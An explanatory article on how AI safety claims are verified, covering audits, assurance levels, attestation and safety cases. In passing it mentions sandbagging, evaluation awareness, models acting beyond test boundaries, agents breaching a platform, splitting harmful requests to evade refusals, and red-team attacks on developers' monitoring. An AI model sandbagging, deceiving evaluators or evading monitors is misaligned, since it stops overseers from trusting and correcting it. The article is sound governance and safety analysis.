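# Verifiable evidence for AI safety claims: audits, attestations and their limits

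## What counts as verifiable evidence for an AI safety claim

A safety claim is a statement by an AI developer, about a system or the company's own practice, that could be true or false. Developers make such claims whenever they release a model, often in a report called a system card. People outside the company can rarely check them, because the test records, the internal versions of the model and the decisions about release are private. To address this, researchers, companies and governments have proposed tests by outside specialists, audits, written safety arguments, computer chips that sign a record of what they run, and legislation. This is now a practical matter for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with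 "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Verifying a claim means checking it without relying on the word of the party that made it. Even a short claim contains a good deal to verify. For example, any frontier developer might publish the sentence "The model we sell today passed our cyber tests before release." Cyber tests measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, or whether it refuses requests to do so.

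### One claim and its links

A customer or regulator who relies on a company's claim that its model passed safety tests assumes seven things: the company sells the same model it tested; the tests ran as described; the company reported all the results; the results reflect the model's real ability; the tests measure the relevant danger; the pass mark is set at the right level; and whoever checked the claim was free to reject it.

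It can be hard to establish that the tested model matches the one sold, because a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and can run each with or without the safeguards customers encounter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, had several checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's limited release in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", so the testers relied on the developer's statement that it matched. The choice of version made a large difference. A variant without trained refusals found a way past a commercial screening program for DNA orders on most attempts, while the launch candidate refused the task outright. In cyber testing, the mismatch can be deliberate. OpenAI (2026) says that some evaluations use lowered safeguards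 to measure underlying capability, and that the results do not describe how the public product ordinarily behaves.

Readers can't tell from a score alone whether the tests ran as described. They also need details such as the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the grading method. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists much of this among the disclosures a frontier assessment needs to make. A test can also depart from its plan. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the boundaries they had intended for the test.

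Completeness is harder to confirm than accuracy, because a reader cannot see results that the company left out. Published figures can also change. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch post for its model GPT-6 Astra and found that one score for a rival model was 87.8% in the early afternoon, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. OpenAI told the magazine that it always verifies results before publication and that adjustments between draft and final version are normal. These were scores in a product announcement, not safety results, and corrections don't prove bad faith. Still, a reader who saw only one snapshot could not tell which figure was right. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that covers what the developer tested, how, and how the results informed its decisions. Such a standard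 makes omissions easier to notice, but the reader still depends on the company for the missing information.

In most tests of dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, so anything that holds the model back can produce a false pass. Testers therefore practise elicitation, adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can. Government AI institutes warn in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that without effective elicitation, an evaluator may miss abilities that a model does not display under default settings. Refusals can also hide ability. On a protein-design test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the best performance SecureBio had seen on every task it would attempt, but refused the highest-level planning steps. A tester who counted those refusals as inability would have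 underestimated the model. Too little testing time can also lead evaluators to miss abilities. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days to assess Astra, although under the standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A more unusual possibility is that the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or underperforms on purpose (sandbagging).

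Whether a test measures the danger is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people think it measures. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking exactly what the developer claims, what it actually tested, and whether the two match. Their worked example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. They argue that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives much weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, and largely fails to support a claim about general reasoning. Developers can also infer too much from a failed test. If a model fails a set of hacking puzzles, the developer needs a further argument to conclude that it could not break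 into a company's live network.

Deciding whether a model has passed a safety evaluation can require judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. A model meets it if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Two competent assessors could look at the same logs and disagree about "many", "hardened" or "novel". A company may also still release a model that meets the threshold. OpenAI states that Astra meets the Critical threshold and that the company released it with significantly stronger protections. "Passed" might therefore mean that a model stayed below the threshold, or that it met the threshold and the company judged its safeguards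 sufficient. A claim is hard to test if it doesn't specify which of these it means.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the checker is free to report bad results. A checker without that freedom may still report the truth, but the report is weak evidence because it would have been the same if the result had been bad. Under SecureBio's published rules, which are meant to prevent this, no funding depends on its findings, and developers may ask it to redact confidential business information but have no authority to conceal unfavourable results.

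Suppose an outsider gives each of these seven conditions a 90% chance of holding. If they were independent, the probability that all seven hold would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and perfect proof of one condition, such as which model ran, would raise it only to 53%. Within a single company the conditions are hardly independent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how they are correlated, though it can never exceed the probability of the least likely condition. A claim can also be true but worthless, as when a company honestly runs a useless test on the right model.

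### What each kind of check can reach

An evaluation tests, under stated conditions, what an AI system can do or tends to do. In an audit, an independent party examines a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, and may use evaluations, records and interviews with staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction, but also uses "evaluation" for the study of organisations.

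An attestation is a signed statement that a claim is true. If an executive signs it, its value as evidence depends on how trustworthy the executive is. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a record of the software it is running, and a forger would have to break the chip's cryptography or obtain its keys. A safety case is a document that uses the results of evaluations, audits and attestations to make a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

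Assurance is the confidence that a check gives to the people who rely on it. An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit gives and which errors or deceptions it has not ruled out. Usage of the word varies. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses it for external compliance audits that end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it for the examination of both processes and technology, because "audit" can suggest punishment after the fact.

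Applied to the cyber claim, the instruments reach different places:

| Link | Evaluation | Audit | Hardware attestation | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model is the one sold | No | Yes, from version and release records | Yes, if the signature covers the model itself | States the assumption |
| Tests ran as described | An outside rerun can help | Yes, from logs | In part: which software ran | Cites the evidence |
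| All results reported | No | Yes, with enough access to internal records | Only for runs on chips that sign | Cites the evidence |
| Model showed its real ability | In part, with strong elicitation | Can review the effort | No | Argues the point |
| Tests measure the danger | No | By expert judgement | No | Argues the point |
| Pass mark is right | No | Can compare it with an outside standard | No | Argues the point |
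| Checker was free to say no | No | Only if someone examines the auditor | No, but it leaves less to the checker's word | Needs an outside reviewer |

Hardware attestation works best for plain facts about computing and cannot show what a test means. A safety case can explain why a test matters but cannot by itself establish that anyone ran it. An audit covers the most rows, but in several of them it relies on an expert's opinion. No instrument can prove that the pass mark is right. An auditor can say whether a developer met a standard, or whether its standard is laxer than others in the industry, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

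### Who checks, and what they check

A first-party check is one a company carries out on itself. The literature disagrees about how to label other checks. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a second party as a contractual counterparty, such as a government department that buys an AI product, or someone the counterparty hires, and a third party as an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes any contractor to the developer as a second party and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls auditors "external" if the examined organisation hires them and "third-party" if it does not.

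SecureBio has contracts with developers and in some engagements asks for funding to cover its costs. It is a third party under the first of these usages and a second party under the next, so readers learn little from the phrase "third-party tested" until the tester discloses who paid and on what terms. Writers on frontier AI tend towards the broader usage. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues apply "third-party" to independent outside auditors even when the company they audit pays them, and treat the payment as a conflict of interest to manage.

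Checks also differ in whether they examine a model or a company. Evaluators can test a model directly by giving it tasks and recording what it does. A check on a company covers how it stores its models, runs its tests, handles bad results and decides to release. The cyber claim appears to be about a model, but three of its links (which version the company sells, how it ran the tests, what it left out) are about what people did. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging one part, such as a single model in isolation, as if that settled the risk of the whole. They point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders. A claim about tests "before release" does not cover the period when staff were already using the model internally.

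### Why governance turned to evidence

Most of this vocabulary entered AI policy through *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report that Brundage, Avin and colleagues published in April 2020. Many AI companies had adopted ethics principles by then, but according to the report, such principles are not binding and it is often unclear what action follows from them. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a company kept to its principles, which fed accusations of "ethics washing". The group behind the report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco a year earlier. It set out to write about trust in AI development in general, then narrowed the subject to claims that someone could check.

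"Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely to be true. This definition does not require certainty, unlike formal verification, which seeks a mathematical proof. The paper's examples of developers' statements show how much the wording matters. An inspector can compare a developer's records with the promise "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", but "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" is too vague to check this way.

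A company and its critics can also argue indefinitely over a phrase such as "adequate safeguards" without either being wrong on the facts. Both sides could reproduce and accept SecureBio's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, after its limited release, refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts while answering 99% of safe ones. The top performers on that test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. Such a finding narrows the disagreement, but it does not establish whether 66% is adequate, and people dispute whether evidence can ever replace argument on that question.

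Brundage, Avin and colleagues also argued that safety claims might reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners if rivals could check them. A developer that cannot confirm that its rivals are taking care has a motive to cut corners before they do.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" groups its proposals into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. The institutional mechanisms are third-party auditing, red teaming (organised attempts to make a system misbehave), bounties for people who report flaws, and incident sharing between developers. The software mechanisms are audit trails that log how a company built and deployed a system, interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), and machine-learning methods that protect private data. The hardware mechanisms are secure chips, precise accounting of the computing power a project uses, and computing resources for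 academics, who could not otherwise reproduce what companies report. The paper also adopts the assurance case, which uses explicit arguments to connect each claim to its evidence. Assurance cases come from safety engineering, where they have long been used for nuclear plants and aircraft, and the safety case for AI comes from the same tradition.

The authors acknowledged that "not all important claims admit verification" and that even a full set of mechanisms would leave governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with the public interest. At the time, there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems. Since then, developers have accepted part of the argument. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says outside tests provide "additional evidence for claims" about capabilities and safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum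 (2025), an industry body, describes them as a complement to companies' internal assessments.

People still disagree about who should produce the evidence and who should check it. Advocates of independent auditing want outside experts to examine developers' systems and records, including private ones. Supporters of safety cases want the developer to write out its whole argument that the system is safe, and outsiders to look for flaws in it. A more technical group prefers to rely on cryptography and signatures from chips, so that a checker has to trust fewer people. Others think that audits will stay weak until the law requires them and a public authority supervises the auditors. Critics of the whole approach fear that it will shift effort from making systems safer to producing evidence that they are safe.

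## The case for independent audits with access to non-public information

Outsiders have reason to discount a developer's claims about its own systems, because the developer profits from a favourable account. Independent researchers have less incentive to flatter, but they usually have only the access that any customer has. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts would get deep access to a company's private systems and records on condition that they keep its secrets. The auditors would check the company's claims. They would also compare its practices with laws, industry norms and its own policies, because a company that makes few claims gives an auditor little to verify.

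The proposal appeared in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but is not trying to become the industry's auditor. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Audits could help insurers price AI risks.

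Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues favour publishing more, which would be cheaper than auditing, but they don't think it can be enough. Some of the most relevant details are dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or of how the filters against this work, would help people trying to make one. Other details, such as training methods, have commercial value. Companies may also keep their riskiest models for internal use, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers, so a researcher who tests the public product never encounters them. Most customers and officials could not judge a complete set of test logs themselves and would need a specialist whose judgement they trust.

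METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has done something like such an audit on a small scale. It read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, which readers of the published version could not have worked out themselves.

Advocates also expect audits to change what companies do. Developers have already fixed safety problems that British and American government testers found before release, and a company that expects an inspection may take more care beforehand. Audits would also let a careful developer prove that it does the safety work it claims. Without that proof, a careless developer can make the same claims for less money, and buyers cannot tell the two apart. Audits work best if nearly all developers take part. If only a few do, they bear the costs while the public remains exposed to risks from the others.

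### Why audit the company and not only the model

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe four ways abstraction errors arise. These errors lead an auditor who has assessed a model correctly to draw wrong conclusions about the company that built it.

Portfolio blindness comes from examining the best-known or best-behaved system and ignoring the rest. A developer may have research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for individual customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even if an auditor correctly finds that the main chatbot is well controlled, an internal coding agent with access to the company's servers could be far riskier.

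Configuration drift occurs when the company runs a different set-up from the one the auditor examined. A model's behaviour depends on the instructions, filters and tools around it, so it can change even if the model stays the same. For example, an auditor might test a model that cannot browse the web. If the company adds a browser a month later and relaxes a filter that produced too many false alarms, the audit report no longer describes the product in use.

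A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single conversation, yet help with it once someone splits the work into innocent-looking steps and spreads them over several accounts. Academic researchers demonstrated this before anyone found it in real use. Judging a system by its parts can also overstate the danger, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk if the controls around it are strong.

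An auditor can miss security risks by examining only a company's public service. The company may protect that service with strict logins, usage limits and monitoring, but leave the servers that store its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) more exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards, so strong protections on the public service would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

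To avoid these errors, a lead auditor would examine the company's models and their safeguards, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware matters because computing power that the company cannot account for may have been used for an undisclosed model. Governance covers who can stop a release, how the company handles incidents, and what incentives staff had when they wrote the safety documents, which helps the auditor decide how far to believe those documents.

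Developments since January have strengthened this part of the argument. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns of risks that now emerge earlier, during development, when there may be no released product to test. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI after its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and alleges that the company's internal culture puts growth ahead of safety. Testing a model could not confirm or refute an allegation about culture, but interviews and internal records might.

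A wider scope, however, makes an audit less precise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a full system, and then to several interacting agents, adds more sources of variance. A judgement about an entire company will depend even more on professional opinion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues accept that confident conclusions are hard to reach at this level, but argue that a precise result about one model can still mislead people about the risk they care about.

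### What different kinds of access allow

Black-box access means an auditor can send a system inputs and study its outputs, much as a customer can. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the system arrives at an output, such as its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor examine everything inside the model, including its weights, architecture and activations (the internal signals it produces while processing an input).

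Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should not rely on a model's outputs alone. At the time, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had access to nothing else. An auditor who gets a model to write a working exploit through a black-box interface has shown that the model can do it, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't, because a different prompt might succeed. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible.

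Deeper access makes a finding that a model lacks an ability more convincing. An auditor who can read the model's written reasoning may see abilities or intentions that the final answer leaves out. An auditor with access to the weights can retrain the model slightly to bring out a suppressed skill, use its internal calculations to design stronger attacks, or look for signs that it is underperforming. A model that still fails after these tests probably lacks the ability, though auditors cannot try every method. Auditors also need a version without trained refusals, since a refusal can look like inability.

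Casper, Ezell and colleagues add a category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Without these records, an auditor could inspect every weight in a model and still not know whether the company left out an unfavourable test result.

Labels for auditor access are used loosely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues list written reasoning and output probabilities under black-box access in one place and under grey-box access in another. Readers of an audit report therefore need to know exactly what the auditor saw and under what conditions. Evaluators have complained of tight query limits, mid-test updates that made earlier results useless, and providers that switched to weaker versions under heavy load without telling them.

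### The four assurance levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. A high level reflects an auditor's confidence rather than approval, since an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. They published their cost estimates in January 2026 and described the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
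| 1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already, with early pilots complete |
| 2: moderate assurance | Several months at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high assurance | Several years, with continuing oversight | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

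At level 1, auditors examine one system. They query several versions of it, switch its safety filters on and off, read a limited set of private documents and interview key staff. They also run their own tests for dangerous abilities and make some attempts to break the safeguards. These methods can detect abilities that show up under standard testing, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation, but not abilities that require skilled elicitation, practices that differ from the paperwork, models the company did not mention, or deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing through the company's interface, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) likens this level to the outside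 evaluations that AI companies already use. Some other industries would not consider it an audit, because it relies so heavily on what the company tells the auditors.

Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They have grey-box access to the key systems and can see safety documentation, samples of training and test logs, and records of how the company allocated computing power and made release decisions. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare statistical signatures to see whether the audited model is the one customers use, and ask staff in safety, security, policy and product teams how decisions are made in practice. This lets them find sloppy work, departures from policy in the areas they examined, and results the company picked because they looked good. They might conclude that they had reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company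 had followed its own release procedure. They would still miss problems in systems they did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud, because they assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not deceiving them. Financial auditors call roughly this degree of confidence "reasonable assurance".

When checking the earlier claim, "The model we sell today passed our cyber tests before release," a level 1 auditor could report how a supplied model performed on cyber tests, but would have to take the company's word that customers get the same model. A level 2 auditor would check this and search the logs for failed tests the company did not mention.

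Auditors working at level 3 have white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any system, process or decision. They stay for years, follow internal communications about safety, and review major training runs and releases as they happen. Software monitors the models for changes in behaviour, and detailed records of computing use help expose undisclosed training. Such auditors could uncover most concealment and corner-cutting, and could state that no hidden training run had exceeded an agreed size. They could be fooled if someone compromised the monitoring equipment, if several parties colluded, or if the hardware arrived with hidden flaws. The authors think that a very sceptical party would still not rely on level 3 when the stakes are very high.

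Level 4 is for parties who expect each other to cheat. The paper's example is an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several teams, chosen independently of one another, would have full access to the organisation and could make unannounced inspections. They would take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, offer rewards to whistleblowers, and use hardware attestation and logs that reveal any alteration. Auditors at this level should catch even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model without safeguards. They could conclude, for instance, that a company had kept to agreed limits on retraining models for dangerous purposes, even allowing for attempts at evasion. They could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown weakness in a trusted cryptographic technique. The paper called this level infeasible at the time, and level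 3 very difficult at best.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced systems. Neither level would reliably expose a company that set out to deceive its auditors, and they acknowledge that audits in general have a weak record of detecting fraud. Their near-term proposals are better suited to finding mistakes, neglect and overly optimistic reporting. These may well be more common than fraud, but a clean level 2 audit offers little reassurance to a reader who suspects a developer of lying.

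It is unclear whether any audit has reached level 2 since then. After the White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that, depending on the work, their assessors can get saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and documentation, and can talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. That covers much of the access level 2 requires, but ITPro mentions no assurance level. To reach level 2, the auditors would also have to repeat some of the company's tests, confirm which model is in use and establish how the company makes its decisions. The four groups also have separate tasks. METR, for instance, will focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's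 own alignment tests. The groups' reports should make it easier to say which level, if any, the work reached.

### When findings expire and how auditors report them

Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to be sure test results apply much beyond the test's specific settings. Those settings often change soon after the test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions on which each finding depends, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model. The finding would expire after a fixed period, or an auditor would downgrade it when something important changed.

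Some findings would expire sooner than others. Auditors might review a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would prompt a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the deployed model's behaviour for changes. If the company gave its model a new hacking tool, auditors would need to review the old cyber result again, but a finding about how the board receives safety reports could stand. Other industries already work this way. Aviation rules, for example, require an organisation to apply for an amended certificate if changes it makes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

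There is no agreement yet on how large a change to an AI system must be to require a new audit. Developers make many small updates, and fully reviewing each one would be too expensive. But small updates can add up, and switching off a single safeguard can matter more than introducing a new model. Automated tools can help by taking a statistical "fingerprint" of a model's outputs and sending an alert when it changes, though there is little research on whether they would detect a changed filter or a new set of hidden instructions. Continuous monitoring can show that an audit finding is out of date, but it doesn't provide a new one. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

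Readers can judge whether a finding still holds only if the auditors explain what they did. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany evaluation results. It covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. The card also lists "obsolescence criteria", the events that would make the findings out of date, such as substantial retraining or use in a new setting. For the cyber claim, a card might record that two testers had three weeks of black-box access with the filters off, that they saw none of the company's internal results, and that their findings expire if the company retrains the model.

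Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, scoring each topic from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how auditors are selected and paid. No report earned the full score for access. Seven of the 20 came from outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute), and all seven scored zero for integrity.

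These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests. An evaluator who plainly stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and justified that choice, would get full marks for review. The sample is small and predates the agreements of late 2026. Even so, the scores suggest that readers of these reports usually lacked the information to tell a shallow test from a deep one.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that auditors publish similar information along with the assurance level. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The report would disclose any exclusions, including those caused by refused access.

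### Cost, trade secrets and scarce expertise

An audit takes money and staff time, and higher assurance levels require more of both. Large developers can probably afford a level 2 audit, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues concede that some small startups might abandon a product if they could not manage even a basic one. Their main reply is to match the level to the risk, so that only the companies with the most advanced systems face the more expensive audits. They also point out that one shared audit can spare many customers their own investigations. Automation may lower prices, though they expect auditors may need to spend the savings on more thorough work as the stakes rise.

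Pressure to keep costs low can also damage the audits. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that a marketplace of auditors will always put speed and cost ahead of safety. He points to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and a bank that did not get the top rating could go to a more compliant agency. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues draw a similar lesson from failures in financial auditing. They propose standard contract terms, limits on how much an auditor may depend on one client, and a public body to inspect the auditors' work. None of these protections is cheap, but a cheaper audit without them could be worse than no audit if it persuaded customers that a dangerous system was safe.

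Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the most useful evidence is often the most sensitive. Model weights, training data and security plans would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Several proposed precautions come from other fields. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean rooms", where a separate team can analyse confidential material without passing it to colleagues who might exploit it. AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with different auditors seeing different parts of the evidence, and could face legal penalties for leaks. The auditors' tests should also be kept secret from the company, which could otherwise prepare its next model for them.

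Technical methods may eventually let auditors run tests without seeing the model or showing the company the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this using protected areas of Nvidia chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. For now, companies that grant deep access mostly have to trust people and contracts.

An auditor who depends on interviews will learn less if staff fear that an honest answer could break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues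 want written agreements that set out what auditors may see and how to settle disputes quickly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. The January 2026 paper estimated that dedicated safety evaluation organizations probably employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Groups this small are unlikely to have all the expertise in machine learning, cybersecurity, biology and corporate governance that a complete audit needs. The paper suggests that a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists as needed, perhaps with a large accounting firm working alongside a small technical one. It also proposes training academic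 researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills, and setting up accreditation for auditors.

They think that these measures could probably provide enough people for broad coverage at the lower levels. But auditors could not meet demand if every frontier developer asked for the highest level at once. A legal requirement that came too early could make audits worse, since auditors with too many clients would have reason to do quick, shallow work. The paper therefore recommends that funders pay for regular public estimates of how many audits the field can carry out at a given quality, so that lawmakers, insurers and government buyers do not demand more than auditors can deliver.

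## The case for safety arguments written by the developer and reviewed by outsiders

Outside auditors have to learn in weeks what a developer's staff learned over months of building a model. The developer chose the training data, watched the model improve and knows which experiments failed. Supporters of safety cases therefore want the developer to write down why it believes the model is safe, so that outsiders can spend their limited time looking for mistakes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that frontier developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means that the risk is not unacceptable.

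The burden of proof also determines what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe. A lack of evidence holds back the release if the developer must show that the model is safe, but allows it if critics must prove that the model is dangerous.

### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties every safety case to "a given context", so a safety case for a chatbot does not cover the same model when it controls a company's servers.

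In a safety case, the author makes a top claim about the whole system and divides it into narrower sub-claims. Evidence, such as test results or records, supports the sub-claims, and the argument explains why the sub-claims together justify the top claim. Assumptions are statements the author relies on without proving. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these parts or the steps between them.

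The sentence "The model we sell today passed our cyber tests before release" is not a safety case, because it doesn't explain why a model that passed the tests is safe. A small case built around it might have this top claim: "Selling this model through our website does not pose an unacceptable risk of a serious attack on a company's network." Its other parts could be:

| Part | Content | If it is false or missing |
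|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim A | In testing, the model could not carry out the steps of a serious attack | The model may be able to help an attacker |
| Sub-claim B | The testers tried hard enough to find the ability if it existed | A low score means little |
| Sub-claim C | Customers get the model that the testers examined | The results describe a different product |
| Evidence | Test logs, a record of the testers' methods, release records | The sub-claims are bare assertions |
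| Assumption | Attackers have no better tools than the testers had | Attackers may succeed where the testers failed |
| Argument | If the testers could not get the model to do this, attackers can't either | The results have no bearing on the top claim |

Suppose the records support A and C, but a reviewer discovers that the testers used a version trained to refuse hacking requests and counted its refusals as failures. This is a defeater for B, because an attacker who got around the refusals might find abilities that no tester saw. The top claim loses its support, even though the developer's original sentence is still true.

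The developer could repeat the tests without the refusals, or add a separate argument that its safeguards would stop an attack even if the model had the ability. A reviewer might think the first argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and the second a 20% chance. The chance that both are wrong is then 2% if the two are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if one mistake would undermine both. Such a mistake is a real possibility here, because a model that is better at hacking than its developer believes may also be better at helping someone evade the safeguards.

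### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the main arguments for AI safety cases into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model will not try to cause it. In the future, developers might also rely on the judgement of AI advisers they have good reason to trust.

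An inability argument needs strong elicitation and tests that are easier than causing the real harm. A model that fails these tests would probably fail at the harder task. This is the simplest argument to check, but it stops working as models improve. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It was less confident than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because its best task-based tests had become too easy to reveal the limits of its models.

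If a developer admits that its model has a dangerous ability, it can argue that its safeguards will keep people from using that ability. It then needs evidence that skilled attackers with plenty of time failed to get past the safeguards, and that the safeguards stay switched on. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a type of automated filter, and gave a worse rating to the risk from already known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so any argument that relied on the filter during those months was weaker than it looked.

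Safeguards can also protect against the model itself. A control argument assumes that the model might act against its developer's wishes and tries to show that monitoring, restricted permissions and human review would catch it or limit the damage. Developers test this by having a team, often with a model's help, act as a misbehaving AI. The result applies only to models that are no better at evasion than that team. METR's *Updates* (2026) describes two such three-week exercises. In the first, a METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Later, two other testers, from METR and Redwood Research, attacked OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The companies can now fix these, but the findings also count against any earlier safety case that assumed the monitors were sound.

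A developer who argues that a model will not try to cause harm needs evidence of how the model behaves when it could get away with misconduct. Researchers study its behaviour in simulated situations, its written reasoning, its internal signals and records of its real use. They also check whether training rewarded bad behaviour. They can test their methods by deliberately training a model with a hidden flaw and seeing whether investigators find it. This kind of safety argument is the hardest to support, because a well-meaning model and a careful deceiver would both behave well, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

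### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

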